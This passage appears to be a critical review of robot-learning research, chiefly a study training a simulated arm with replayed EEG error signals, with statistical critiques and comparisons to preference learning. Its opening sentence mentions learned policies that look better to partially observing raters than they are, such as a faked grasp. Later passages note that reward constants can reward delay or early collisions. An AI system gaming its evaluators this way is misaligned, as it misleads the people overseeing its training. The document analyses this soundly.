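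The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows more generally that if people see only part of what happens, training on their judgments can favor a policy whose performance looks better than it is. A second camera would help people spot a false grasp, but it wouldn't show them contact forces.

### Comparisons on real arms

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a real Franka arm with human comparisons of whole attempts. They found that asking which attempt is better overall can be too vague. When plating toast, for example, the robot might pick up the toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Their method instead asks raters to compare the attempts separately on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or damage. For the toast task, raters made up their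 own criteria, using 41 different labels.

The reward model scores each attempt on every criterion. The policy, which starts from a pretrained vision-language-action model, then learns to reproduce recorded attempts with these scores included in its instructions. At test time, the researchers ask for high scores. They compared this with imitation that added the robot's successful attempts to the training data, and with a single overall preference:

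| Task | Pairs compared | Imitation with added successes | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | – | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

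For the "more pairs" column, the researchers collected about 5,250 overall choices across the four tasks, compared with 1,109 for the "same pairs" column. The average success rate barely changed. However, the bowl task disadvantages the single-preference policies, because only the policy with separate criteria can receive a request for a particular bowl. Without that task, the averages are 73% for separate criteria, 39% for the larger set of overall choices and 40% for imitation. Separate criteria still have a large advantage, although each average comes from only 20 trials per task.

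Using separate criteria also saves time because a rater watches each pair of clips once and answers several questions about it. This made labeling about 1.85 times as fast per label. The criteria can also change. In early rounds of folding shorts, raters focused on whether each fold happened, and later they focused more on wrinkles and alignment. An engineer would have had to revise a reward formula to make the same change.

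A real arm can also learn from very few comparisons if it has recordings to start from. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person made five comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The method then estimated labels for thousands of other pairs, and a Sawyer arm succeeded more often than it did with the human labels alone. But the method also used 50 demonstrations per task, half of them failures, so the comparisons may have done little more than separate success from failure.

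*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used scores instead of comparisons to teach a Kinova arm to peel vegetables and fruit. A good peel is thin, even and continuous, and these qualities are hard to combine in a formula. One expert rated the thickness of the peel for every half second of a recording, then scored the whole peel. The policy first learned by imitating 50 to 200 recorded strokes. Training with the expert's scores then improved its performance by up to 40%, although those tests had only five trials each. The policy learned one expert's standard, and the researchers note that other people might weigh the qualities differently.

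### When to compare and when to write a formula

Comparisons are most useful when people can see the difference between good and bad behavior but can't easily write it as a formula, as with an elegant backflip or a carefully set table. People can also rank two failed attempts, so a robot arm can get useful feedback before it first succeeds.

When a program can measure the goal directly, such as a robot's speed or whether a memory card is inserted, a formula or an automatic check is usually better. Asking people to compare thousands of clips would add cost and noise without much information. *Residual Reward Models* combines the two approaches, using prior knowledge about the reward so that less has to be learned from comparisons.

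Comparisons are harder to use when a real robot arm learns from scratch. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, warn that learning from comparisons while the robot practices requires people to stay involved in training and may expose them or the hardware to unsafe movements early in the process. Learning from recordings avoids these problems, but raters can then judge only the recorded behavior.

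People also overlook aspects of a task when they teach a robot. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) estimate from demonstrations which aspects the person neglected. The robot then shows pairs that differ in those aspects and tells the person what to focus on. In a user study, the choice of pairs and the explanation each helped the robot learn the reward more accurately, and they worked best together.

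*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, argues that comparing every possible pair causes severe fatigue and that even selecting only the most informative pairs requires too much interaction. Using brain signals might take less effort, since the person would only have to watch.

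## A simulated arm trained on three rewards

In the can-carrying study, Kim and colleagues tested whether an arm can learn from the brain signals of a person watching it. They trained the same simulated arm with a reward for completing the task, with a dense reward built around an expert path, and with a reward that included decoded brain signals. They scored all the policies with the same formula.

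### The task and the training runs

Kim and colleagues made the can task by adding the four obstacles and the marked spot to a task in which an arm lifts a cube off a table. The cube task is one of nine simulated tasks that Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe in *robosuite*.

Lifting is among the easiest of the nine tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm Kim and colleagues also use, on all nine. It solved lifting, door opening and a two-armed peg task, but made only slow progress on the other six, including one in which an arm sorts objects into containers. Carrying a can past four obstacles is therefore likely to be hard for this algorithm with any reward.

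Each policy trained for 150 attempts of 1,000 steps. The total was exactly 150,000 steps, which suggests that attempts continued after the can was in place. If so, the constant in the 1 − p reward did not reward the arm for delaying.

Twelve decoders supplied the values of p, one for each participant in an existing set of EEG recordings of people watching a real robot. Each decoder learned from the other eleven participants' recordings. Kim and colleagues trained the policy with five random seeds per participant, varying its initial network weights and random choices, for a total of 60 training runs with brain signals.

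### Three rewards and one score

All three rewards include the same two terms, a reward for success and a penalty when the gripper hits an obstacle:

completion reward = success − collisions

dense reward = success − collisions + closeness to an optimal path

brain-signal reward = success − collisions + w × (1 − p)

Here p is the decoded probability that the watcher saw an error, and w is the weight of the human feedback, 0.1 by default.

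Suppose the gripper passes very close to the bottle without touching it. The completion reward for that step is zero. The dense reward is high if the optimal path also runs close to the bottle. The brain-signal reward depends on the watcher. It is 0.02 if p is 0.8, and 0.08 for a step on a wider pass where p is 0.2. The difference is small, but it recurs at every step of the pass, whether or not the arm ever delivers the can.

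Kim and colleagues tested each policy at regular intervals, with five attempts each time. They recorded the success rate and two measures of the route. *Path efficiency* is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the path the arm took, so 0.5 means the arm traveled twice as far as necessary. *Path deviation* is the root mean square distance between the arm's path and the ideal one. They also calculated every policy's return from the same score, which combined success, collisions and alignment with a predefined expert path.

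### What the arm learned

The early phase covers the first 50,000 steps, the middle phase the next 50,000 and the late phase the rest:

| Phase | Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Completion | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 0.74 ± 0.26 |
| Early | Dense | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.50 ± 0.32 |
| Early | Brain signals | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.59 ± 0.29 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
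| Middle | Completion | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.53 ± 0.21 |
| Middle | Dense | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.71 ± 0.27 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Middle | Brain signals | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.57 ± 0.23 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |
| Late | Completion | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| Late | Dense | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Late | Brain signals | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives identical figures.

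The best-supported result is that the arm learned much more with the brain-signal reward than with the completion reward. With the completion reward, it almost never delivered the can, and never in the late phase. With the brain-signal reward, it succeeded in 39% of late-phase attempts. Returns were also higher with the brain-signal reward for all twelve participants.

The completion reward might have done better with more training. Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 0.22 for the completion reward alone in a follow-up study on a similar task, with 250,000 training steps. The arm in the original study also lacked the demonstrations or relabeled goals that made completion rewards workable in other experiments. So the result shows that brain signals help a completion reward when training is short and no other aid is used.

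The success rate of 0.54 with the dense reward is a low standard for what Kim and colleagues call "ideal" performance. The rate had more than doubled since the middle phase and may well have kept rising. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, notes that a learning curve still climbing probably shows early learning and not final performance. The comparison therefore measures how fast the arm learns with each reward. It also covers only one dense formula, and a better or worse one might have changed the size of the gap.

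### Is 0.39 comparable to 0.54?

Kim and colleagues conclude that brain signals led to performance "comparable" to that of the dense reward. They also say that the gap in returns narrowed in the middle phase. But the gap in success rates grew from 4 percentage points to 8 and then 15, even as the success rate with brain signals rose from a third of the dense reward's to about 70%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. The dense reward's standard deviation was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50 for rates that average 0.54, which is possible only if every rate is 0 or 1. If every policy had the same 54% chance of success, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.22 across groups of five attempts. So the dense reward probably produced some policies that nearly always delivered the can and others that nearly always failed, with few in between. The standard deviation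 of 0.39 for brain signals suggests a similar but less extreme split. For results like these, the share of training runs that learned the task would be more informative than the average success rate.

How much the 15-point gap means depends on the number of training runs. The dense reward involves no participant, and the paper's wording leaves open whether the researchers trained with it five times in total or five times for each of the twelve participants. If the ± values are standard deviations across runs, the two cases give very different results:

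| Runs with dense reward | Runs with brain signals | 95% interval for the difference (brain signals minus dense) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | −0.70 to +0.40 |
| 60 | 60 | −0.30 to 0.00 |

With five runs, the data are compatible with either reward being far better, while with 60 the dense reward is probably better, though the difference barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance. Neither interval supports calling the two rewards "comparable", which would require setting a margin, such as ten points either way, and an interval that stays inside it. A fairer summary of the averages would be "somewhat worse than the dense reward, and much better than the completion reward".

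*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven. Testing each trained policy more often helps only with part of the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation gives about 170 for rates of 0.39 and 0.54. But those trials would compare two particular policies, and another seed might have produced a policy that always fails. *Physical AI* therefore treats variation between seeds separately.

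Such problems are common in robotics. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 reported how many trials they used to measure a success rate. He also calculates that with 20 trials per policy, an 18-point gap in success rate could still favor the worse policy.

Kim and colleagues also note that for some participants, the return was higher with brain signals than with the dense reward. They suggest that signal quality, the strength of people's responses or their engagement may explain the differences between participants. Chance could also explain many of them. If all twelve decoders had a true success rate of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.39 between runs, the average of five runs would have a standard error of 0.17. About two of the twelve decoders would then reach 0.54 by luck.

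### The expert path in training and in the test

The common score has the same three parts as the dense reward, so the policy trained with the dense reward was trained on what the score measures, while the other two policies got no information about the path.

This makes the result for brain signals more impressive in one way, because the arm trained on them came close to the dense reward's return for several participants, on a score that partly measures something it had never learned to do. But the comparison favors the dense reward as a test of which policy is better.

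More seriously, this score can't detect the benefit Kim and colleagues hope for, an arm that keeps the clearance people want. Suppose the expert path passes 3 cm from the bottle and the watcher would prefer 10 cm. An arm that learned this preference perfectly would lose points for leaving the expert path every time it passed the bottle, just as an arm that wandered for no reason would.

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower path efficiency with brain signals to their goal, which was to match the user's implicit preferences rather than find the shortest path. This could be true, since people may prefer a longer path. However, nobody measured how much clearance these participants or anyone else wanted from this arm, so the low efficiency could reflect either movement that suits people's preferences or poor movement.

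They also treat path deviation as evidence of alignment with people, because the arm stayed closer to the ideal path with brain signals (0.45) than with the completion reward (0.52). It is hard to accept both arguments. If the ideal path is just a short route, staying close to it is little evidence of what people prefer. If the ideal path already includes the clearance people want, its length includes the detour, and a path efficiency of 0.59 means the arm traveled much farther than that clearance required. The dense reward also had a slightly lower deviation (0.43), so by this measure it matched people's preferences at least as well.

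In the late phase, the arm trained on the completion reward had a path efficiency of 0.60, practically the same as the 0.59 with brain signals, although it never delivered the can. Path efficiency must therefore include failed attempts, in which the arm can still move in a fairly short line. We can't tell from these averages how direct the successful deliveries were. With brain signals, about six in ten late attempts failed, so the 0.59 may mostly describe failures.

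The changes over time don't fit the argument about preferences very well either. With brain signals, the success rate rose from 0.02 in the early phase to 0.39 in the late phase, but path deviation fell only from 0.48 to 0.45 and path efficiency stayed at 0.59. With the completion reward, deviation fell from 0.74 to 0.52 without any human feedback. If the watcher's reactions were gradually steering the arm toward a preferred route, one would expect the route to change most with brain signals. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which the extra reward helped the arm learn to grasp and deliver the can but had little effect on its route.

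### Raising the weight

Kim and colleagues also compared three values of w. With the default of 0.1, the arm improved only gradually. With 0.4, it did moderately better, though less consistently. With 0.7, it learned fastest and had the highest return in the late phase. They suggest starting with a low weight, so that the arm explores, and raising it as training progresses.

The largest weight they tried was the best. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends widening the range when this happens, because the best value may lie outside it. In the follow-up study, which used the centered reward of 0.5 − p, a weight of 0.3 was best and 0.5 did worse than no feedback. The tasks, rewards and training lengths differ, so the two sets of weights can't be compared directly, but it would be risky to assume that more weight is always better.

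It is also unclear whether these returns include the feedback reward itself, since the paper describes the curves for the three weights as training performance. If they do, a larger weight raises the return even if the arm behaves identically. With an average p of 0.4, the feedback adds 0.06 per step at a weight of 0.1 and 0.42 at 0.7, or 60 and 420 over an attempt of 1,000 steps. Kim and colleagues say that they evaluated all policies with the common score, which would avoid this. Success rates for each weight would have settled the question, but the paper gives them only for one setting, presumably the default.

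Choosing the best of several weights for the brain-signal reward also gives it an advantage if the dense reward's settings stay fixed. The highest of three noisy averages tends to overestimate true performance, because it is often highest partly by chance. Kim and colleagues could correct for this by retraining with the chosen weight and new seeds, and by tuning the weight of the dense reward's path term just as carefully.

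### Why weak decoders might still help

Most of the decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, but a few were barely better than chance. The arm did better even with those few than with the completion reward alone. Kim and colleagues consider this robustness one of the study's main contributions.

A weak decoder could plausibly help. Suppose a decoder outputs 0 or 1 and makes its mistakes at random. With 90% accuracy, a good movement receives on average 0.8 × w more reward than a bad one. The difference is 0.4 × w with 70% accuracy and 0.1 × w with 55%. Good movements still receive more reward on average in all three cases, and a critic that learns from thousands of stored steps can average out much of the noise, so a weak decoder works like a strong one with a smaller weight.

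But by this reasoning, a decoder close to chance should help very little, at least at a weight of 0.1. If it helps a lot, something other than the watcher's judgment may be responsible. For example, adding a random positive number to the reward at every step could change how the arm explores. Kim and colleagues report that returns were generally higher with better decoders, which suggests the signal mattered at least somewhat. A more direct test would be to train the arm again with the same values of p in shuffled order. If the arm still learned to deliver the can, the brain signals would not be the reason.

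Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used recordings from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated arm picking up and placing a cube. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks brain activity through slow changes in the blood. They then added noise to the decoder's output. Using this output to adjust the critic's value estimates made the arm learn faster, but the benefit shrank as the noise increased. Adding it to the reward, as Kim and colleagues did, made little or no difference, with or without noise.

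Their arm needed the brain signals less because it learned with Hindsight Experience Replay, which can solve tasks like this one from a completion reward. Both results can therefore be right, since brain signals in the reward may be valuable to an arm that would otherwise learn nothing but add little once it has a good source of successes.

Santaniello and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels for good and bad movements came from a nearly optimal policy and may not match what the participants thought. This limitation applies to the argument about preferences, because a decoder can be accurate on such labels and still miss a person's dislike of a movement labeled good.

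### A measurement that would decide

The simulator records the position of every object, so the first step takes almost no work. For each successful delivery, Kim and colleagues could report the smallest distance between the arm and each obstacle, and where the path was longer than necessary. If the arm trained with brain signals learned to keep its distance, its extra travel should be near the bottle and the cereal box, and it should stay farther from them than the arm trained with the dense reward. If the extra travel is mostly in open space, the arm is wandering rather than avoiding obstacles.

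A wide gap would still not prove that people like it. Testing that would require people to compare clips of successful deliveries by the two policies, starting from the same position, without knowing which reward produced which clip. Using only successes would keep the dense reward's higher success rate from deciding the outcome. If people preferred one policy's deliveries 65% of the time, about 85 independent comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The clips should come from many training runs because the differences between seeds are so large.

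These choices could also be used to test the rewards directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person chooses the better attempt in each of a number of pairs, and a program checks which attempt has the higher return under a given reward. With P pairs on which the two agree and Q on which they disagree, the coefficient is

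(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

where X is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as a tie and Y the number that only the person does. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order every time.

Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of deliveries, and a reward for following the expert path agrees with 12 of the choices and disagrees with 8. The coefficient is (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. If the brain-signal reward agrees with 16 and disagrees with 4, its coefficient is 0.6. A completion reward would produce many ties, because two clean deliveries receive the same reward. With 10 ties, 9 agreements and 1 disagreement, its coefficient would be 8/√(20 × 10) = 0.57, higher than the path-following reward's 0.2.

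In this example, the brain-signal reward matches what people want better than the path reward does, and its lower path efficiency no longer counts against it. If the figures were reversed, the argument about implicit preferences would fail, however well the arm delivered cans. Under the assumptions of Muslimani and colleagues' proof, the coefficient also doesn't penalize potential-based shaping, so a dense reward wouldn't score lower merely for offering harmless guidance.

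The pairs have to include the differences being tested. If the arm stays well clear of the bottle in every clip, a high coefficient doesn't show that the reward matches the person's preferences about clearance. The measure also has a short track record. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using the preferences of one researcher who had judged 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners could see the coefficient and 20% if they couldn't. With only five or six people in each group, the size of that benefit is very uncertain, but the study shows that one person can label enough clips to calculate the coefficient.

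## Where the brain signals came from and how much weight they bear

Kim and colleagues replayed EEG recordings while the simulated arm trained to carry a can. Another laboratory had made the recordings years earlier, from people who never watched the arm. What the arm could learn from the recordings depends on what those people were reacting to and on how the program matched each recording to a movement of the arm.

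### A key press and a turning head

The recordings come from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). A white square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key as quickly as possible. In one session, a cursor then moved toward or away from the square. In the other, a small humanoid robot, NAO, crouched in front of the screen and turned its head toward or away from the square. Both movements took 130 milliseconds.

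The program sent the cursor or the head the wrong way in 20% of trials in half of the blocks and 50% in the other half, so that people wouldn't get used to one error rate. Each participant did 500 trials per session, with an average of about 325 correct movements, 159 programmed errors and 16 wrong key presses by the participant. Ehrlich and Cheng discarded the trials with wrong key presses.

The programmed errors were unmistakable because the participant had just chosen a direction and the machine either followed it or didn't. Nobody judged a route, a grasp or the gap between a gripper and a bottle, so the recordings can't show how people judge clearance. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results extend to actions whose correctness depends on a person's own interpretation. Their participants had also given the commands themselves, and error responses tend to be larger in people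 who control a device than in people who only watch it.

A frame also appeared around the square 200 milliseconds after the movement ended, green for correct and red for incorrect. Kim and colleagues cut the recordings into two-second segments aligned with the start of the movement, so their decoder could also use the brain's response to the frame. The brain clearly responded to the movement itself, because the signals for error and correct trials differed most about 260 milliseconds after it began, before the frame appeared. But some of the later signal may be a response to the color red, and a robot arm gives no such cue when it makes a mistake.

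Ehrlich and Cheng trained a decoder for each participant and tested it on other trials from the same session. The decoders were 90.6% accurate for the cursor and 69.0% accurate for the robot, and accuracy was lower with the robot for every participant. The researchers suspect that the robot's head turns were harder to take in than the movement of the square cursor. A moving robot arm would probably be even harder to take in.

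Ehrlich and Cheng also tested each decoder on the same person's other session, which differed only in the moving object. Decoders trained on the cursor were right 68.3% of the time on the robot, almost as often as decoders trained on the robot. However, they detected only 34.9% of the errors, compared with 66.1% for decoders trained on the robot. Their overall accuracy was close because they were better at recognizing correct movements, which were more common. Decoders trained on the robot were right 73.1% of the time on the cursor, well below the 90.6% for decoders trained on the cursor. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against reusing a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it.

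This problem didn't arise with the simulated arm because the replayed recordings came from the same experiment as the decoder's training data. It would arise when decoding signals from someone watching a real arm, unless researchers first recorded that person watching arms.

### Eleven participants or twelve

Thirteen people took part in the original experiment. Ehrlich and Cheng excluded subject 1 because of corrupted data and subject 12 because of medication, leaving eleven. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) note in *ERP-XTTN* that the public dataset contains the same eleven. Fava, Villani and Sabattini (2025), who reused the recordings in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, also report eleven participants.

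Kim and colleagues report twelve participants in both of their papers, as does Kim in the thesis, without explaining the extra one. If twelve is a miscount, the can-carrying results come from eleven decoders and 55 training runs with brain signals, instead of twelve and 60. If one person's data appeared twice, that person's decoder would have trained on its own test data, and its accuracy would be too high.

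The reported accuracies are also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues describe their recordings as responses to robot actions but don't say which session they used. They report that most of their decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time, although each was trained only on other people's recordings. That would be surprisingly good for the robot session, where decoders fitted to each person averaged 69.0%.

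It would be plausible for the cursor session. Wyman and Hirshfield trained EEGNet, the type of decoder Kim and colleagues used, on ten people's cursor recordings and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for every participant. The average AUROC, the probability that the decoder rates a randomly chosen error as more error-like than a randomly chosen correct movement, was 0.858. Chance is 0.5, and participants' scores ranged from 0.607 to 0.984. Wyman and Hirshfield filtered the signal using only past samples, as a live decoder must, so their scores are a fair guide to how well one could work with a cursor.

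A decoder can have high accuracy without detecting any errors. About 67% of the usable trials were correct movements, so a decoder that labeled every trial "no error" would be about 67% accurate. Fava and colleagues trained decoders on these recordings and tested them on six people from another experiment. They report accuracies of up to about 80% and recall, the share of errors detected, of over 99%. But for their best-scoring decoders, the published figures are consistent with one another only if about 80% of the test trials belonged to the class that the researchers counted as errors. Errors were the minority, so the labels were probably swapped, and these decoders probably labeled almost every trial "no error".

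### What linked a recording to a movement?

Each training run in the can study lasted 150,000 steps, but one participant's session contains only about 484 usable trials. If every step used a reading from that session, the program drew on each trial about 310 times. At the original pace of three seconds per trial, a live participant would have needed 125 hours to supply that many readings.

The program therefore had to choose which recording to play after each movement. Kim and colleagues write that a "streaming ring buffer" (a block of memory in which new data replaces the oldest) fed "time-aligned epochs" (segments of the recording) to the decoder. Their follow-up adds that the program streamed the epochs sequentially. This explains how the data reached the decoder, but not why a particular epoch followed a particular movement. Neither the two papers nor the thesis states a rule for this,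 and none of them links to code that would show one.

Suppose first that the program played the recordings in order, whatever the arm did. The arm might swing the can into the bottle while the decoder read a trial in which NAO had turned its head correctly. The average reading would then be the same after good and bad movements. If that average is p̄, the expected feedback is α × (0.5 − p̄) for every action in every state, so it can't be used to rank actions. If all attempts are equally long, the feedback adds the same expected amount to every policy's return.

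Such a reward might still change how the arm explores, but a random number generator would do the same.

If a rule chose the recordings, the feedback would contain useful information, but all of it would come from the rule. For example, the program might have played an error trial whenever the gripper moved toward an obstacle, and a correct trial otherwise. The reward would then be the rule's output, made weaker and noisier by the decoder's errors. The rule would be an engineered dense reward that the papers don't describe, and the arm could learn to keep its distance from the bottle only if the engineer had put clearance into the rule.

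It's unclear from the published results which of these happened. The word "sequentially" suggests that the program played the recordings in order, which would also explain why decoders barely better than chance still helped. But returns were generally higher with better decoders, which suggests that a rule linked the recordings to the arm's behavior. A success rate of 0.39, compared with zero for the completion reward, would also be a large effect for feedback unrelated to that behavior.

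In both cases, the arm wasn't learning from anyone's opinion of its movements, so the experiment can't support the claim that brain signals aligned the arm with people's implicit preferences.

Replaying recordings under a stated rule would still be a reasonable way to test whether a learning algorithm can tolerate a real decoder's mistakes. Researchers use scripted teachers for a similar purpose when robots learn from comparisons of clips. But replay makes the problem easier in two ways. It can give every step its own reading, whereas a two-second segment of a live watcher's brain signal would cover 20 movements of an arm that acts ten times a second. Replay can also make the decoder's mistakes independent of the movement, so that they average out. A live watcher's eyes might follow every fast swing and leave the same electrical trace each time. If the decoder mistook that trace for a response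 to an error, the robot would learn the wrong lesson, and more data would reinforce it.

### Shuffling the recordings

Training the arm on shuffled decoder readings would help show which case applies. Shuffling preserves the average reward and its variation but breaks any connection to the arm's movements. If the arm then loses its advantage, a rule must have linked the recordings to its behavior.

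A second test would then be needed to separate the effect of the rule from that of the brain signals. The researchers could train the arm directly on the rule's verdicts, and in another set of runs reverse some verdicts at random, as often as the decoder gets them wrong. If the arm learns the same way with these artificial mistakes as with the recordings, the recordings add nothing beyond a realistic error rate. Neither test requires new participants.

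Wyman and Hirshfield ran a comparable test on their own decoder, which compares each EEG segment with template waves from a typical error response. When they inverted the templates, the score of the decoder's matching component fell from 0.81 to 0.19, so its decisions depended on the shape of the waves. They also tested a version with a less constrained final stage. It scored 0.82 with both the correct and the inverted templates, so its high score did not show that it used the templates as intended.

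The equivalent for the arm would be to reverse the sign of the centered feedback, rewarding movements that the decoder classifies as errors. If the arm learned from the original feedback which movements were good, it should perform worse with the reversed feedback than with none.

### The longer follow-up

In their follow-up, Kim and colleagues trained an arm on a similar task for 250,000 steps. They used the centered feedback α × (0.5 − p) and tried five weights:

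| Feedback weight α | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (completion reward and collision penalty) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

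The benefit looks smaller here than in the first study, mainly because the completion reward now led to some success by itself. The best weight raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 39 in the late phase of the earlier experiment. Kim and colleagues didn't include a dense reward this time.

They also don't say how many training runs each row covers. If each row covers 60 independent runs and the ± values are standard deviations across them, the 95% interval for the gain at α = 0.3 extends from about 0 to 0.30. With five runs, it would extend from −0.46 to 0.76. Even with 60 runs per row, the interval for the drop at α = 0.5 would include zero.

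Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights consistently reduced collisions, but the table doesn't support this. The average number of collisions was higher than without feedback at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only slightly lower at 0.3. The standard deviations are also so large that a single bad attempt can change the average considerably. For example, an average of 1.86 with a standard deviation of 15.17 could come from one attempt in 68 with about 126 collisions and none in the rest.

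They interpret the low figure at α = 0.5 as a sign of cautious movement that might suit safety-critical robots. That is possible, but the arm delivered the can in only 14% of attempts, and it could also have avoided collisions by staying away from the objects it was supposed to move.

### What centering changes

The best weight was 0.7 in the first study, the highest of the three tested, and 0.3 in the follow-up. The first study used the formula w × (1 − p), and the follow-up used α × (0.5 − p). At the same weight, the first formula's value is always higher by half the weight, or 0.35 per step at a weight of 0.7.

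If all attempts are equally long, the constant doesn't change the best policy, and the disagreement about weights would have to come from the tasks, the length of training, chance, or the constant's effect on how the arm learns. The follow-up reports a success rate for every weight, which is better evidence than the returns in the first study.

The constant matters much more if success ends the attempt. Suppose finishing earns a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.99, the weight is 0.3 and the readings average 0.4. Waiting one step before finishing reduces the return by 0.1, because discounting shrinks the 10 by 1%. The arm still does better by waiting under the 1 − p formula, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for that step, but not under the centered formula, which adds only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

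Centering doesn't remove the problem completely. If the arm behaves so well that the readings average 0.1, each step adds 0.12 to the total reward, and waiting is again worthwhile. If the readings average 0.7, each step subtracts 0.06, so ending the attempt sooner by any means increases the total. That includes a collision, if collisions end the attempt and the penalty is small.

A reading of 0.5 isn't necessarily neutral either. A decoder that has learned only how common errors are in its training data will output about 0.33 every time, because 159 of the 484 usable trials were errors. The centered formula then gives the arm a reward of 0.17α at every step. This constant reward may help explain why weak decoders seemed to work, if it changed how the arm explored. Training the arm with a constant reward of the same size and no decoder would test this.

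### How noise weakens the signal

A yes-or-no decoder that is right 69% of the time for both errors and correct movements shrinks the reward gap between good and bad movements to 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 of its full size. At a weight of 0.1, the gap is 0.038 per step.

A learning algorithm can recover a difference this small by averaging. With about twelve readings each of a good movement and a bad one, the gap is twice its standard error. With a perfect decoder, one reading of each would be enough. Averaging works only if the algorithm can recognize that the twelve movements were alike, which is hard because an arm almost never repeats a movement exactly.

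The actual error rates of Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders give the following gaps. The last column assumes that 10% of movements are errors:

| Trained on | Tested on | Errors detected | False alarms after correct movements | Gap | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | 87.3% | 7.8% | 0.80 | 55% |
| Robot | Robot | 66.1% | 29.4% | 0.37 | 20% |
| Cursor | Robot | 34.9% | 13.6% | 0.21 | 22% |
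| Robot | Cursor | 70.3% | 25.3% | 0.45 | 24% |

On the robot task, the cursor decoder was almost as accurate as the robot's own decoder, but its gap was only slightly more than half as large. The gap matters more than accuracy for an arm that learns from the average reading.

Most alarms are false when correct movements greatly outnumber errors. Out of 1,000 movements with 100 errors, a decoder with 69% accuracy raises 69 correct alarms and 279 false ones, so about one alarm in five is real. With errors in 35% of movements, as in Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, 55% of alarms would be real. If the arm improved until only 2% of its movements were errors, about 4% of alarms would be real.

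This doesn't shrink the reward gap, because the gap compares the reward after a bad movement with the reward after a good one. But collecting enough readings of a mistake takes longer once the mistake is rare. The effect matters most for a robot that reacts to single alarms. If an arm stopped whenever the decoder reported an error, four out of five stops would be false alarms.

### Decoding while people watch real robots

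Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, leaving out papers that only developed decoders. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%, so 69.0% for a turning head is an ordinary result. The 54% figure comes from a test with only two people. These accuracies are hard to compare because a decoder that always output "no error" would be right 80% of the time in an experiment with 20% errors and 65% of the time in one with 35%.

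All 13 studies took place in laboratories. In most of them, the robot made programmed mistakes at random in 20% to 35% of trials. A learning robot makes mistakes in nearly every attempt at first and much less often later, and its mistakes range from slight to serious. Some of the studies used naturally occurring errors, which Achanccaray and colleagues consider closer to real use.

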